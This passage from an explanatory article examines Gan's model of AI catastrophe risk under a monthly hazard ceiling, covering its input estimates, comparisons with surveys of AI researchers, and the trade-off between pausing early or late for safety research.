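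The 8% chance of catastrophe depends on the plan as well as the ceiling. If the hazard stayed at 4.92% a month for all 30 months, it would never exceed the ceiling, but the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The risk under the plan is much lower because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk should therefore cap the risk over the whole period as well as in each month.

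Gan states that the inputs are judgments. The 75%, the 18 months and the year of permissible delay come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. So does a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict regulation, which Gan uses to work out how much safety research achieves, assuming that the regulation amounts to a 12-month pause at the start. He also assumes that the lab obeys and that the danger ends when it completes the final model.

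Surveys of AI researchers report much lower median probabilities, of 5% to 10%, though their questions don't match Gan's scenario exactly. Gan finds that a lower starting risk doesn't change the productivity the lab needs, but that is because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. With the ceiling fixed at 4.92% a month and a full-speed risk of 10%, the minimum learning time falls from 17 months to about six. Someone who accepts the lower estimate should find the two promises easy to reconcile, but the higher estimate gives reason to worry that no plan will reconcile them.

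A trigger might also leave little time to respond in this scenario. At full speed the hazard rises from 0.47% a month to a rate of 1.2 a month, high enough to make a catastrophe within the following month about 70% likely. Three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. If the lab ran at full speed until the hazard reached the ceiling in month 13, and only then took its year for safety research, the final model would stay under the ceiling on the same figures only if research were at least about 0.94 times as productive as assumed. If the lab did the research first, the minimum would be 0.69. An early pause therefore leaves much more room for error in the assumed productivity of research, whose true value nobody knows.

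It may also make sense to pause later, because more advanced systems may teach researchers more. According to Gan, a later pause can be worth more than an early one in Nick Bostrom's 2026 multi-phase model. Koh and Sanguanmoo, also in 2026, found that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when people are still learning how dangerous a technology is. Their uncertainty is about the danger, whereas Gan's is about how fast research can reduce it. If safety research becomes much more productive as models improve, the lab may do better saving some of its permitted delay for later. But a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling, and in Gan's scenario the first breach comes in month 13, or sooner if safety research is less productive than he assumes.
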